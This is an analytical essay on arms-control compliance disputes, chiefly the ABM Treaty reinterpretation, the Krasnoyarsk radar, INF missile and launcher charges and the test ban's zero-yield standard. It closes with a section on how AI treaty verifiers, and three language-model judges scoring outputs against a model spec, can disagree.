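Two lawyers could accept the same facts about the laser test and disagree about whether it broke the treaty. A Soviet lawyer who holds the restrictive reading would call the laser an ABM system because the Americans built it to counter strategic missiles in flight. Since the laser was based in space, this lawyer would conclude that Article V(1) banned the test and that the United States is in breach. An American lawyer who holds the permissive reading would answer that Article V(1) does not apply because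 the laser contains no interceptor, launcher or radar. This lawyer would accept that Statement D applies, but would conclude that the United States has complied because a single test is not a deployment.

The readings disagree about only a small part of what the treaty covers:

| Activity | Permissive reading | Restrictive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research on any technology | Allowed | Allowed |
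| Testing a 1972-type interceptor at a fixed site on a test range | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a 1972-type interceptor from orbit | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Testing a laser weapon at a fixed site on a test range | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a laser weapon in orbit, in the air or at sea | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Deploying a laser weapon | Forbidden without a further agreement | Forbidden without a further agreement |

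A laser is easy to distinguish from a 1972 interceptor, but the experiment the Pentagon wanted in 1987 was harder to classify. The Pentagon planned to launch a set of sensors, called Delta 181, in early 1988 and hoped to add a small rocket that would home in on a target's heat and destroy it by collision. In a second *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, from March 1987, Nitze asked whether even the permissive reading would allow this. Article V(1) barred testing the rocket from space if it was an ordinary ABM interceptor missile, and Article VI barred giving it the ability to counter strategic missiles if it was not an ABM interceptor at all. The Pentagon's lawyers therefore had to describe it as a hybrid, an ABM interceptor that worked on other physical principles because of its guidance system.

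Holmes and Weinrod accepted that description because the interceptors of the 1960s used radar guidance and nuclear warheads. Nitze had doubts, since the United States had been working on a heat-seeking interceptor when it signed the treaty, and no one had argued then that the guidance system exempted it. Some officials proposed a still wider reading, under which one new component would exempt a whole system from everything except Statement D. Nitze thought common sense would reject this reading, and asked what Washington would say if the Soviets fitted new guidance to the Galosh interceptors around Moscow and claimed the same exemption.

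The Soviet position in 1987 was stricter than the traditional American one. According to a summary by Hank Cooper, an American negotiator, in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on discussions that year, Moscow held that the treaty permitted only the systems listed in Article II. It offered to allow laboratory research on new principles as a concession, but wanted to ban all testing in space of components based on them. By then there were at least four readings of the same few sentences in the treaty.

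### What the negotiators agreed

Sofaer's best evidence came from the secret record of the negotiations. In August 1971 President Nixon instructed the American delegation to seek a ban on developing, testing and deploying new kinds of mobile system. For fixed systems it was to seek only a ban on deployment, because the United States wanted to keep testing land-based lasers. The delegation was to preserve this option without drawing attention to it. It proposed one article with two paragraphs, one for mobile systems and one for new technology at fixed sites. The Soviets were ready to accept limits on mobile systems in September but resisted the ban on fixed ones until February 1972.

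The American draft of the ban on mobile ABM systems had named interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices" that could perform the same functions. The Soviets proposed replacing the list with "ABM systems or their components". On 15 September Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet negotiator on this article, said that the new wording made "other devices" unnecessary. When an American asked what the new wording covered, Karpov agreed that it meant "any type of present or future components". Harbour calls this the strongest possible evidence that the Soviets had accepted the American position.

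Sofaer replied that Karpov might have been thinking of improved versions of the existing components, such as faster interceptors. The words "any type" do not fit that explanation well. Still, the record consists mostly of American cables and memoranda, so historians know Karpov's answer only from the American side.

Other parts of the record support Sofaer. That autumn the Soviets wanted to define ABM systems by their components, and they kept objecting to limits on future systems after accepting the mobile ban. Holmes and Weinrod add that the Americans tried to include technologies such as lasers in the definition and withdrew the proposal when Moscow refused. Nitze recalled in 1987 that the United States had tried and failed to ban devices capable of substituting for the listed components, and that Statement D was the compromise. His recollection carries some weight because he was one of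 the negotiators. However, Koplow (1989) notes in *Constitutional Bait and Switch* that Nitze was also the only negotiator to hold a post in the Reagan administration and the only one to endorse the permissive reading.

Harbour gives two reasons for the continued Soviet objections. The question of fixed lasers was still open that autumn, so an objection to "future systems" need not have concerned mobile ones. The Soviets also feared that a vague definition would cover their anti-aircraft missiles. In December the Americans joined their own functional definition to the Soviet list of components with the phrase "currently consisting of". The Soviets quickly dropped their objections, reassured because the list left out air defences. This explanation accounts for more of the record than Sofaer's does, though Harbour concedes that real ambiguities remain. Both delegations were often deliberately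 unclear because they were trying to learn about the other's lasers without revealing anything about their own.

A recording of the meeting on 15 September might show what Karpov meant, but it would be evidence about the treaty's history, not about anyone's conduct under it. If he had misunderstood the question, the laser in the example above would still have destroyed the same missile from the same orbit, but the interpretation of the treaty might change, and with it the verdict on compliance.

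### What officials said before 1985

The Senate held hearings on the treaty in the summer of 1972, and both sides later searched the transcripts. Holmes and Weinrod quote William Rogers, then Secretary of State, who wrote that the treaty would not permit deployment of a future ABM system that "did not consist of interceptor missiles, launchers, and radars". They take his silence about testing as a sign that he thought it was legal. They also quote Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who told senators that "development work" on new principles was not prohibited.

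Neither statement helps decide between the readings, because both readings forbid deploying new systems and allow development at fixed sites. The useful evidence is testimony that fits only one reading. General Bruce Palmer, the acting Army chief of staff, told the senators that the United States could look at futuristic systems "as long as they are fixed and land-based". Rogers wrote in his official report that Article II defines an ABM system "in terms of its function". Even the sentence that Holmes and Weinrod quote favours their opponents, since Rogers applies the term "ABM system" to something with none of the 1972 components. Nunn concluded that Sofaer had found no statement that would require anyone to give up the restrictive reading. Sofaer had at first argued that the hearings supported the permissive reading, but he later abandoned that claim.

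The two countries' later conduct is harder to use as evidence. Neither tested a new kind of missile defence in space between 1972 and 1985, which is consistent with the restrictive reading. But Sofaer observed that neither could easily have done so with the technology it had. The absence of tests is therefore poor evidence that either country felt bound not to conduct them.

The two governments' statements from those years are more informative. From 1979 the President sent Congress detailed annual reports on the arms control effects of American weapons programmes, after a review by several agencies. The report for 1984 applied the ban on space-based systems to directed-energy weapons "or any other technology". On the Soviet side, Karpov told American negotiators in 1976, during talks on a different treaty, that the word "currently" had suited the ABM Treaty because that treaty had no time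 limit and the parties expected new kinds of system to appear. In April 1983 General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet General Staff said in an interview that Article V(1) banned defences based on "lasers, microwave radiation" and the like.

Holmes and Weinrod dismiss the Soviet statements because they began only after Reagan announced SDI, and because many appeared in newspapers, where a government does not normally state its official interpretation of a treaty. That is a fair objection to Chervov's interview, but it does not apply to Karpov's remark, which he made in a formal negotiation seven years before SDI. On the American side, Nunn reported that Sofaer and his allies had not identified any official statement before October 1985 that took the permissive position.

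The Vienna Convention's rules, which count later practice if it establishes the parties' agreement, therefore favour the restrictive reading. The ABM Treaty's text also supports that reading, as does the negotiating record, though less decisively. The dispute continued partly because some in Washington did not accept that the Convention's rules should decide it.

### Which sources count

In *Law's Empire* (1986), published during the dispute, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of disagreement about the law. He calls the facts that make a legal claim true the "grounds of law". In an empirical disagreement, two lawyers agree on the grounds but disagree about whether they hold in a particular case. Both may accept, for example, that a speed limit is law if the legislature enacted it, but disagree about whether it did. In a theoretical disagreement, the lawyers disagree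 about the grounds themselves. They may know everything the legislature did and said, and still dispute whether its unstated purpose affects what the law is.

Dworkin was writing about national law, but the ABM dispute contained both of his kinds of disagreement, empirical and theoretical. The argument over what Karpov had said in September 1971 was empirical. The theoretical disagreement appears in Nitze's memorandum of March 1987, in a section on the legal standard for judging the treaty. Nitze wrote that Smith, Rhinelander and most senators relied on the Vienna Convention and on the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes summaries of the law. The United States had signed the Convention but never ratified it. Nitze said people had long argued for a different principle, that the United States should not be bound by an interpretation of a treaty with the Soviets that the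 Soviets did not regard as binding on themselves.

In his 1985 memorandum, Nitze wrote that Moscow accepted only the obligations in the articles and in understandings to which it had agreed in writing. Karpov's answer on 15 September was oral. Two American lawyers could therefore agree on exactly what Karpov said and meant, but disagree on its legal effect. One would conclude that the parties had shared an understanding of Article V(1), and that this settled its meaning. The other would conclude that the Soviets had never formally bound themselves to that understanding, so the Americans had not either. Archival documents could not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what such documents can prove.

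Nitze thought this argument supported the State Department's phrase "fully justified" rather than the Pentagon's preferred "legally correct". "Fully justified" means only that a state may reasonably hold the permissive reading, while "legally correct" implies that the other reading is wrong. Sofaer himself conceded that the traditional reading was "plausible", though he saw "serious shortcomings" in it.

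Reciprocity was a weaker defence by 1987 than it might have been earlier, because the Soviets were insisting on a reading at least as strict as the traditional American one. Washington could hardly complain that the restrictive reading would bind only the United States. Moscow may have adopted its strict reading to stop SDI, and Harbour leaves out every Soviet statement made after October 1985 because of that possibility.

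The 1972 Senate hearings raised a separate theoretical disagreement because they matter differently in international law and US constitutional law. As Koplow explains, what American officials told senators could not bind the Soviet Union, which was a party only to the treaty it had negotiated. Under the US Constitution, however, a treaty needs the Senate's consent, and the Senate consents on the basis of what officials tell it. The testimony could therefore be strong evidence of what the President owed the Senate, even if it was weak evidence of what the United States owed the Soviet Union.

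Some people in the dispute departed from their usual theories of interpretation. Koplow finds it ironic that conservatives who wanted judges to construe the Constitution strictly now wanted to reread treaties freely, while some of their opponents on the left now stressed original intentions. This suggests that some of them chose a theory for its result, though it does not make either theory wrong. There were exceptions, such as Sidney Graybeal, who had negotiated Article V(1) with Karpov and rejected the permissive reading even though he supported SDI.

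### Who may change a reading

People who agree on a treaty's words and on the sources can still disagree about who has the authority to interpret it officially. In October 1985 this was unclear within the administration. McFarlane announced the new reading on television, and Harbour could not establish whether the President had approved it. It was clearer that the United States could state its own interpretation but not impose it on the Soviet Union, which rejected it. Koplow points out that neither party can change a treaty's terms by its own later statements, and that amending it takes the agreement of both.

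The hardest fight was between the President and the Senate. By early 1987 the Pentagon was pressing to apply the permissive reading to actual tests. Nunn responded with a series of reports, delivered in the Senate between 11 and 13 March and on 20 May, in which he rejected Sofaer's analysis of the ratification hearings, later practice and the negotiating record.

Sofaer told a joint hearing of two Senate committees that same March that the Senate consents "to the treaty that was made, irrespective of the explanations" it receives. Senator Joseph Biden, who was chairing, asked him to repeat this and called it "absolutely staggering". Sofaer later wrote that he had meant only the treaty's effect between states. In May he set out a test for its domestic effect, under which an official's explanation would bind later presidents only if it was clearly intended and the Senate had generally understood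 it and relied on it when giving consent. Critics called this the Sofaer Doctrine. According to Koplow, it meant that senators might have to write an explanation into their formal consent to be sure of it, and a single treaty could need dozens or even hundreds of such clauses.

Nitze's question about whether SDI needed the new reading had meanwhile become more pressing. The physicist Sidney Drell told him in March 1987 that the quarrel was senseless, because for about a decade neither reading would hold up necessary work. According to the State Department's record of the conversation, Drell said the guidance package of a space interceptor weighed about 20 pounds and had to shrink to perhaps two before it was usable, which was laboratory work. The Pentagon told Nitze it needed realistic tests in space. When he asked which tests, and how the new reading would justify them, it refused to discuss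 the details.

Congress used its control of spending to prevent such tests. The defence authorisation act for 1988 and 1989 limited SDI to tests that the administration had already described, all of which fitted the restrictive reading. As a compromise with the White House, the act did not mention that reading. The United States therefore kept to the restrictive limits while the President and the Senate disagreed about whether the treaty required them.

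The Senate dealt with the question of authority in 1988, when it considered the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. On 26 May it voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition requiring the United States to interpret the treaty according to the understanding that the President and the Senate shared at the time of consent, including what officials had authoritatively told the Senate. A president who wanted a different interpretation would need the Senate's consent to a new agreement, or an act of Congress. The next day the Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5.

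Reagan ratified the INF Treaty and then wrote to the Senate on 10 June that he could not accept any reduction of his constitutional powers. Senator Robert Byrd answered that Reagan had accepted the Senate's condition when he exchanged the instruments of ratification. Nunn said that the condition was now law and that a president's letter could not change it. Koplow calls the outcome an impasse. The condition applied only to the INF Treaty, so it did not decide what the ABM Treaty meant or whether Reagan had been entitled to reinterpret it.

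The permissive reading remained the official American position under Reagan's successor, George Bush. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that it considered the restrictive reading correct, under which the treaty banned developing and testing mobile and space-based systems whatever their technology. The Soviet Union had dissolved by then, and the wording of Article II and Statement D had not changed since 1972. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

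## Disputes in which fact and meaning depend on each other

During the argument over lasers in orbit, the United States was also accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the ABM Treaty with a radar in Siberia. In this mixed dispute, the two governments disagreed about both what the radar was for and where the treaty allowed each kind of radar. Under some readings of the treaty, the radar's purpose was irrelevant.

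A swap test is one way to separate the factual and interpretive parts of a mixed dispute. The analyst supposes that one side accepts the other's account of the facts and checks what they would still disagree about, then repeats the exercise supposing that it accepts the other's reading of the treaty instead.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

A large phased-array radar steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. Depending on its design and position, it can warn of a missile attack, track satellites or direct interceptors. The treaty's negotiators worried about these radars because they take so long to build. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, cite an estimate of five to seven years for a Soviet one. A state could stockpile interceptors in secret and deploy them fairly quickly, so one that already had the radars would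 have finished the slowest part of a national missile defence.

Article VI therefore required each party to put any future early-warning radar "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar at the edge of a country can detect incoming missiles, but if it faces outward it can't follow them over the interior and guide interceptors to them. Agreed Statement F banned large phased-array radars except for early-warning radars that met the conditions of Article VI, radars at permitted missile defence sites and test ranges, and radars that the parties used to track objects in outer space or monitor each other's compliance. It set no condition on location for these last two uses.

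In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar of this type under construction near the city of Krasnoyarsk. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced north-east, across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory. The Soviet Union did not deny this, but said the radar would track satellites. According to Podvig and Woolf, it also proposed a definition of "periphery" that would make the site legal. Its delegates argued that nobody could judge compliance until the radar was working.

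The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, which instructed the delegation to a 1988 review of the treaty, contains the American answer to the satellite claim. The antenna's tilt suited it to watching the horizon, as an early-warning radar must. Satellites in medium and high orbits would cross its field of view only occasionally, and the Soviets had other radars that could track them better. The radar also filled a large gap in the Soviet network for detecting missiles. Some Pentagon officials suspected that it could direct interceptors as well, a suspicion that Podvig and Woolf reject. That disagreement was also factual, but it did not affect the verdict, because Article VI banned an inland early-warning radar whether or not it could direct interceptors.

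Three members of Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visited the site during a trip to the Soviet Union in late August and early September 1987. They concluded that the radar would be poor at tracking satellites or directing a missile defence, and was probably meant for early warning. Podvig and Woolf report that the visitors found that its location and orientation conflicted with the treaty. According to Koch and colleagues, the visitors also thought the radar was not yet a violation because construction was at too early a stage. The two accounts are compatible, since a radar might break the treaty only once it is finished.

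The visit therefore weakened the Soviet factual claim and raised a new question about when a building site becomes a deployment under the treaty's language. Koch and colleagues reply that the negotiators wanted to catch illegal radars long before the radars could support a national defence. That is a good argument from the treaty's purpose, but the ordinary meaning of "deploy", which suggests equipment ready for use, gives the visitors some support.

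### What the radar's purpose could decide

Nitze also discussed Krasnoyarsk in his October 1985 memorandum to McFarlane, pointing out that Statement F does not qualify its exception for tracking objects in space. Read by itself, the sentence allows such a radar anywhere. He wrote that the American charge depended on reading Statement F in light of the whole treaty's purpose, while the Soviet defence relied on the sentence alone. The permissive reading of the treaty also relied on isolated sentences, so Nitze warned that it was "not self-evident" that the United States would gain from that method.

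How much the radar's purpose matters depends on which of these readings one accepts:

| The radar's purpose | Statement F by itself, Soviet definition of "periphery" | Statement F by itself, ordinary meaning of "periphery" | Statement F in the light of the whole treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking satellites | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if it could also serve as an early-warning radar |
| Early warning | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

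The radar's legality depends on its purpose only in the middle column. Under the Soviet definition of "periphery", the radar was legal whatever its purpose. Under the reading Nitze attributed to his own government, it was probably illegal either way, since even a radar built for satellites could have warned of missiles.

If the Soviet Union had conceded in 1983 that the radar was for early warning, the two governments would still have disagreed about the meaning of "periphery" and about when deployment begins. If it had instead conceded the ordinary meaning of "periphery", they would still have disagreed about whether the radar was for tracking satellites. If the United States had conceded on "periphery", the whole dispute would have ended, whatever the radar was for.

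By 1988 the American delegation was relying on both methods of interpretation. Its instructions cited Article I, with its general ban on preparing a national missile defence, to show why the radar was so serious, but defended SDI by reading Statement D alone. This inconsistency was less damaging than Nitze feared. Once the evidence showed that the radar was for early warning, Washington could establish a violation from the text of Article VI and no longer needed to appeal to the treaty's general purpose. The inconsistency would have mattered a great deal if the radar had been for tracking satellites, as the Soviets claimed.

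The Soviet Union made a countercharge, and its facts were hardly in dispute. The United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain with large phased-array ones, and neither site is on the edge of American territory. In its instructions, the State Department answered that Article VI covered only radars deployed after 1972, and that new equipment at an old site was not a new deployment. In the same instructions, it accused the Soviets of starting an illegal deployment at Gomel, where the evidence included the base for a radar that the Soviets had moved from a test range. The two positions are compatible because Gomel was a new location for that radar, but both depended on what "deploy" means. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit.

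At meetings of the treaty's consultative commission, Soviet representatives eventually conceded that the Krasnoyarsk radar was badly suited to tracking satellites. Soviet leaders then offered to stop construction if the United States did the same at Thule and Fylingdales, later to remove the equipment in return for a promise not to withdraw from the treaty, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the radar was a "clear violation".

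Former Soviet officials have since said the government first considered a legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, but rejected it because building on permafrost would be difficult and expensive. They say the government knew Krasnoyarsk would break the treaty and expected the Americans to treat this as a technicality. If that is right, it never believed its own definition of "periphery", and the interpretive disagreement was partly a pretence.

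### Missiles and launchers under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with their launchers. It did not cover missiles for ships and aircraft. A state could test those from a fixed launcher on land, but it could not then test or deploy the same missile on a mobile land launcher.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking this rule, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. According to the United States, Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range that the treaty banned for ground-launched missiles, then tested it from a mobile launcher over a shorter distance. Either test could have been legal by itself. Together they would show that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile of the banned range, but only if both tests used the same missile. Russia replied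 that the missile it had tested to the longer range was a different one.

This was almost entirely a factual disagreement, and Washington's handling of it made it hard to resolve. The United States did not publicly name the missile until late 2017 or explain how the tests amounted to a violation until November 2018. It showed evidence to some NATO allies, who accepted the charge, but never gave Russia or the public its evidence that the two missiles were identical. Podvig and Woolf judge that the evidence was convincing "by all indications". In *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, a reply to their study, Stefanovich, an analyst at a Moscow research institute, observes that intelligence has been wrong before. The allies' agreement gives the charge some support, but outsiders still can't check the comparison between the missiles.

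A Russian admission that the missiles were the same would have ended the dispute, because both governments understood that the treaty forbade moving such a missile to a mobile launcher. Since they already agreed on that reading, a Russian concession on it would have changed nothing. If the United States had conceded that the missiles were different, it would have lost its main evidence, but it could still have argued that the 9M729 was able to fly more than 500 kilometres even though nobody had tested it that far. The two governments would then have argued over what the treaty meant by a cruise missile's range capability, which Podvig and Woolf say it defined rather vaguely. This interpretive disagreement would have appeared only if Russia had won on the facts.

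Russia's best-known countercharge concerned the Mk-41 launcher, which American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed launchers of this kind on land to hold missile defence interceptors. Russia argued that these launchers could also hold cruise missiles and were therefore illegal. The United States insisted that they complied with the treaty.

Soon after the treaty ended in August 2019, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same type. According to Stefanovich, this apparently validated the Russian concern. The test supports the factual part of the charge, that such a launcher can fire a cruise missile from land. It does not settle the interpretive part, whether the treaty classed a launcher by what it could fire or by what its owner had used it to fire. Washington could have admitted the capability in 2016 and still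 maintained that a launcher holding only interceptors was legal. If it had instead accepted that capability was enough to break the treaty, the two sides would have had to compare the launchers on land with those on ships, and inspectors could have helped with that.

Around the turn of the century, long before the American charge, Russia also objected to armed drones and to the missiles that the United States used as targets in its missile defence tests. The United States did not hide that it flew armed drones, so that complaint was almost purely interpretive, and inspecting a drone could not have resolved it. The treaty defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays in the air mostly by aerodynamic lift, and it covers those that are launched from the ground and deliver a weapon. An armed drone arguably fits that definition, although it returns afterwards, unlike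 a missile. Stefanovich reports that Russia found the Russian text especially favourable to its case.

### How small an explosion the test ban forbids

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not define an explosion, which matters because weapons laboratories use chemical explosives to compress plutonium and study how it behaves. In a subcritical experiment, each atom that splits causes on average fewer than one other atom to split, so the reaction dies out. In a supercritical experiment, the average is above one and the reaction grows, though it may stop after releasing very little energy.

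The zero-yield reading of the treaty forbids any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, however small, while a more lenient reading would allow reactions below some threshold. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, says that the negotiators agreed on the zero-yield meaning, and the word "any" fits it well. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, October 2026) states that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban this way.

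It is less clear what Russia, China and the United States have promised to do until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more states to ratify it. As signatories, the three must not act against its object and purpose, and each has declared its own moratorium on testing, whose scope it can choose. In 2020, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted, American officials expressed concern about China's adherence to the zero-yield standard "adhered to by the United States", a phrase that leaves open whether China had adopted the same standard. Rusten recommends that the three governments discuss how each interprets its commitment.

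The American allegations became much more specific in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said that China had carried out nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had hidden them by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity that muffles the seismic signal. Eleven days later, his colleague Christopher Yeaw added that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles away, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that day. He attributes the event to "a singular explosion" and sees very little possibility that it was anything else, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

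Robert Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart. His coordinates put them about 60 kilometres from each other, though position estimates can be poor for events this weak. Yeaw located his single explosion at the Lop Nur test site, whereas Rusten places both events more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. Floyd said the network can identify explosions consistent with nuclear tests if they are about 500 tonnes or more. Both events were far below that, and he concluded that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

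With the constants that Khalturin and colleagues give for Semipalatinsk, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to 10^((2.75 − 4.45)/0.75) kilotons, or about five tonnes. If a cavity had weakened the signal as much as a fiftyfold cut in yield would, the explosion would have been about 270 tonnes. Neither figure is an estimate of what happened in 2020, because the constants come from much larger tests at a different site. But the same small signal could come from a few tonnes of explosive or from a muffled nuclear device many times as powerful, and seismologists can't tell which without knowing whether there was a cavity.

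China called the allegations "outright lies". *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) notes that China did not comment on the seismic events. China also did not argue that a small enough test would be legal. DiNanno claimed that China had concealed the tests because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". The dispute about June 2020 is therefore factual on both governments' accounts.

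The evidence for the charge remains thin. A 2019 American report said that China "probably carried out" tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018 but did not find a violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In its unclassified report of April 2025, the U.S. State Department (2025) identified no new problems with any state's moratorium. In October 2026 the Arms Control Association still considered the seismic data inconclusive and said that nobody had independently confirmed the charge. The Association campaigns for the treaty, but its assessment of the data agrees with Floyd's.

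If China admitted to a nuclear explosion with a yield of hundreds of tonnes, hardly any plausible reading of "any nuclear explosion" would exclude it. Lawyers could still argue about a signatory's obligations when a treaty is not in force. If China only confirmed the zero-yield reading, the dispute would not change.

The older American charge against Russia mixes fact and interpretation more evenly. Washington has accused Russia of conducting supercritical tests since 1996 and has described their yields as very low. If Russia admitted to such experiments but argued that they released too little energy to count as explosions, the dispute would become interpretive. If it accepted the zero-yield reading and denied the experiments, the dispute would be factual. The State Department also relies on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, under which Russia must give notice of planned tests. A Russian admission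 would raise the further interpretive question of whether the experiments met that treaty's own definition of a "test".

The choice of reading also determines which instruments are useful. If the ban began at 500 tonnes, the existing network could check most of it. Under the zero-yield reading, many forbidden experiments would be too small for the network to identify. Rusten suggests that states put neutron detectors at their old test sites to show whether an experiment produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which is the deciding question under the zero-yield reading. The detectors could also reassure Russia, which has questioned the chemical explosions that the United States sets off underground in Nevada. The US government says these explosions help it learn to detect small nuclear tests, and it carried out another in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted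 experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

American policy has also made the rule depend on the facts. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said this would not include nuclear explosions. But Yeaw later said, the Star Tribune reported, that an equal basis "presumes a response to a prior standard", which China or Russia had set. On that view, what the United States may do depends on what it believes its rivals have done. If its finding about June 2020 is wrong, the United States could loosen its own standard to match a test that never took place.

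### The objection that law and fact do not differ

Some legal theorists would say that these disputes are hard to divide because questions of law and questions of fact do not differ in kind. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo defend this view in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* (2003). They argue that what a law requires is itself a fact, which people discover from evidence about what a legislature enacted and what courts have decided. Lawyers call some questions legal and others factual largely by convention. In American courts, the label often reflects a decision about whether a judge or a jury should answer the question.

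The argument also applies to treaties. What "periphery" meant in 1972 depends on what two delegations wrote and said, which is a matter of historical fact, just like what Soviet engineers built in Siberia. The objection is most convincing for questions of application, such as whether the Soviets had already "deployed" the unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk. An advocate can present such a question as one of wording or of fact, as with the launchers at Belmark's depot.

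The distinction can survive this objection because it requires only that different evidence bear on the two sorts of question, not that they differ in kind. The visitors to Krasnoyarsk could learn which way the antenna pointed, but they could not learn from anything they saw there how far from the border the "periphery" extends. The negotiating record might help with the meaning of that word, though it contains nothing about the antenna. Engineers who can examine two Russian missiles are the right people to ask whether the missiles are identical, but they have no special authority on whether a launcher becomes illegal because of what it could fire.

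The treaty parties do have that authority, which is a second practical difference. They can settle what their treaty means by agreeing on it, but agreement can't make two identical missiles different. Russia and the United States came close to trying to do that under START, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, which did not allow Russia to put more warheads on its existing Topol-M missile. In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf describe the two missiles as essentially identical. The parties nevertheless agreed to treat the RS-24 as new and to tell the missiles apart by a red-painted box on the RS-24's container. Their agreement changed what the treaty allowed Russia to deploy.

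Allen and Pardo's argument still makes it hard to use the distinction to choose a decision-maker. If "factual" merely means "for the jury", calling a question factual gives no reason to send it to the jury. To avoid this circularity, one can ask each side what would change its mind before anyone has chosen who will decide. A government's disagreement is factual if it would drop its charge on seeing that two missiles have different engines and fuel tanks. It is interpretive if the government would keep the charge whatever the engineers found, and drop it only on learning that both delegations had meant to allow such missiles.

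Governments do not always answer that question honestly, and sometimes they concede for other reasons. The Soviet leadership had known for years where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and what it could do. Podvig and Woolf think the public evidence against it had become too strong to resist, but also that Gorbachev wanted to conclude START. American officials had reportedly warned that this would be difficult while the radar remained. Stefanovich adds that Moscow hoped to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty.

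## How AI verifiers trained on different readings would disagree

The Soviet government chose its definition of "periphery" and could drop it when it wanted another treaty more. An AI verifier acquires its reading less deliberately, partly from its initial training texts, partly from later training on legal opinions or past verdicts, and partly from the instructions and treaty text it receives with each case. A government may control some of these sources and overlook others, so two governments could unintentionally end up with verifiers that read the same treaty differently.

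Suppose the verifiers of Arland and Belmark each review 1,000 launcher movements. Both find that 100 launchers had permanent bases in the border zone and that 840 never entered it. The other 60 came in overnight for repairs. Arland's verifier counts any overnight stay as stationing and reports 160 breaches, while Belmark's counts only permanent bases and reports 100. They disagree about all 60 repair stays and nothing else. Opposed readings should produce this kind of consistent disagreement about one class of case.

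Disagreements can also be scattered. If both verifiers took "station" to mean keeping a launcher ready for use, they might still disagree about 60 launchers with partly dismantled engines. Arland's verifier might report a breach in about half of those cases and Belmark's in the other half. Either a vague word or chance could cause this. Both pairs of verifiers disagree 60 times in 1,000, so the total doesn't show which pattern is present.

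### Three judges and one rulebook

The closest experiment to this used OpenAI's "model spec", a long document on how the company's AI models should behave, in place of a treaty. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a choice between two values and collected answers from five OpenAI models. They then gave the whole spec, each request and its answer to three other language models acting as judges: Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge reasoned about possible violations and called the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

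Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1 per cent as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5 per cent and Gemini 36.5 per cent. To measure their agreement, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of verdicts that match, and *Pₑ* is the share that would match if the judges flagged the same proportion of answers but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *P* averaged about 0.72 over the three pairs of judges. The judges flagged 40 per cent of answers on average, so two random verdicts would both be flags 16 per cent of the time and both be passes 36 per cent of the time, which makes *Pₑ* 0.52. Kappa is then 0.42, which Zhang and colleagues call moderate.

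Kappa says how much the judges disagreed but not in which pattern. In the example above, the verifiers with opposed readings of "station" have a kappa of 0.73, well above that of the three judges, although they disagree about every single repair stay. The direction of the disagreements is more informative, and it follows from the published flag rates and agreement rates:

| Pair of judges | Same verdict | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged |
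|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 76.8% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

On about a tenth of all the answers, o3 flagged the answer and Claude passed it, so Claude was not simply stricter than o3. Gemini and o3 flagged nearly equal shares of the answers but disagreed on almost a quarter of them, with each flagging about as many that the other passed. Over the whole rulebook, then, the differences look more scattered than constant. But a judge could still be consistently strict about one provision and consistently lenient about another. Zhang and colleagues report that no judge was uniformly strict or lenient, which fits either explanation.

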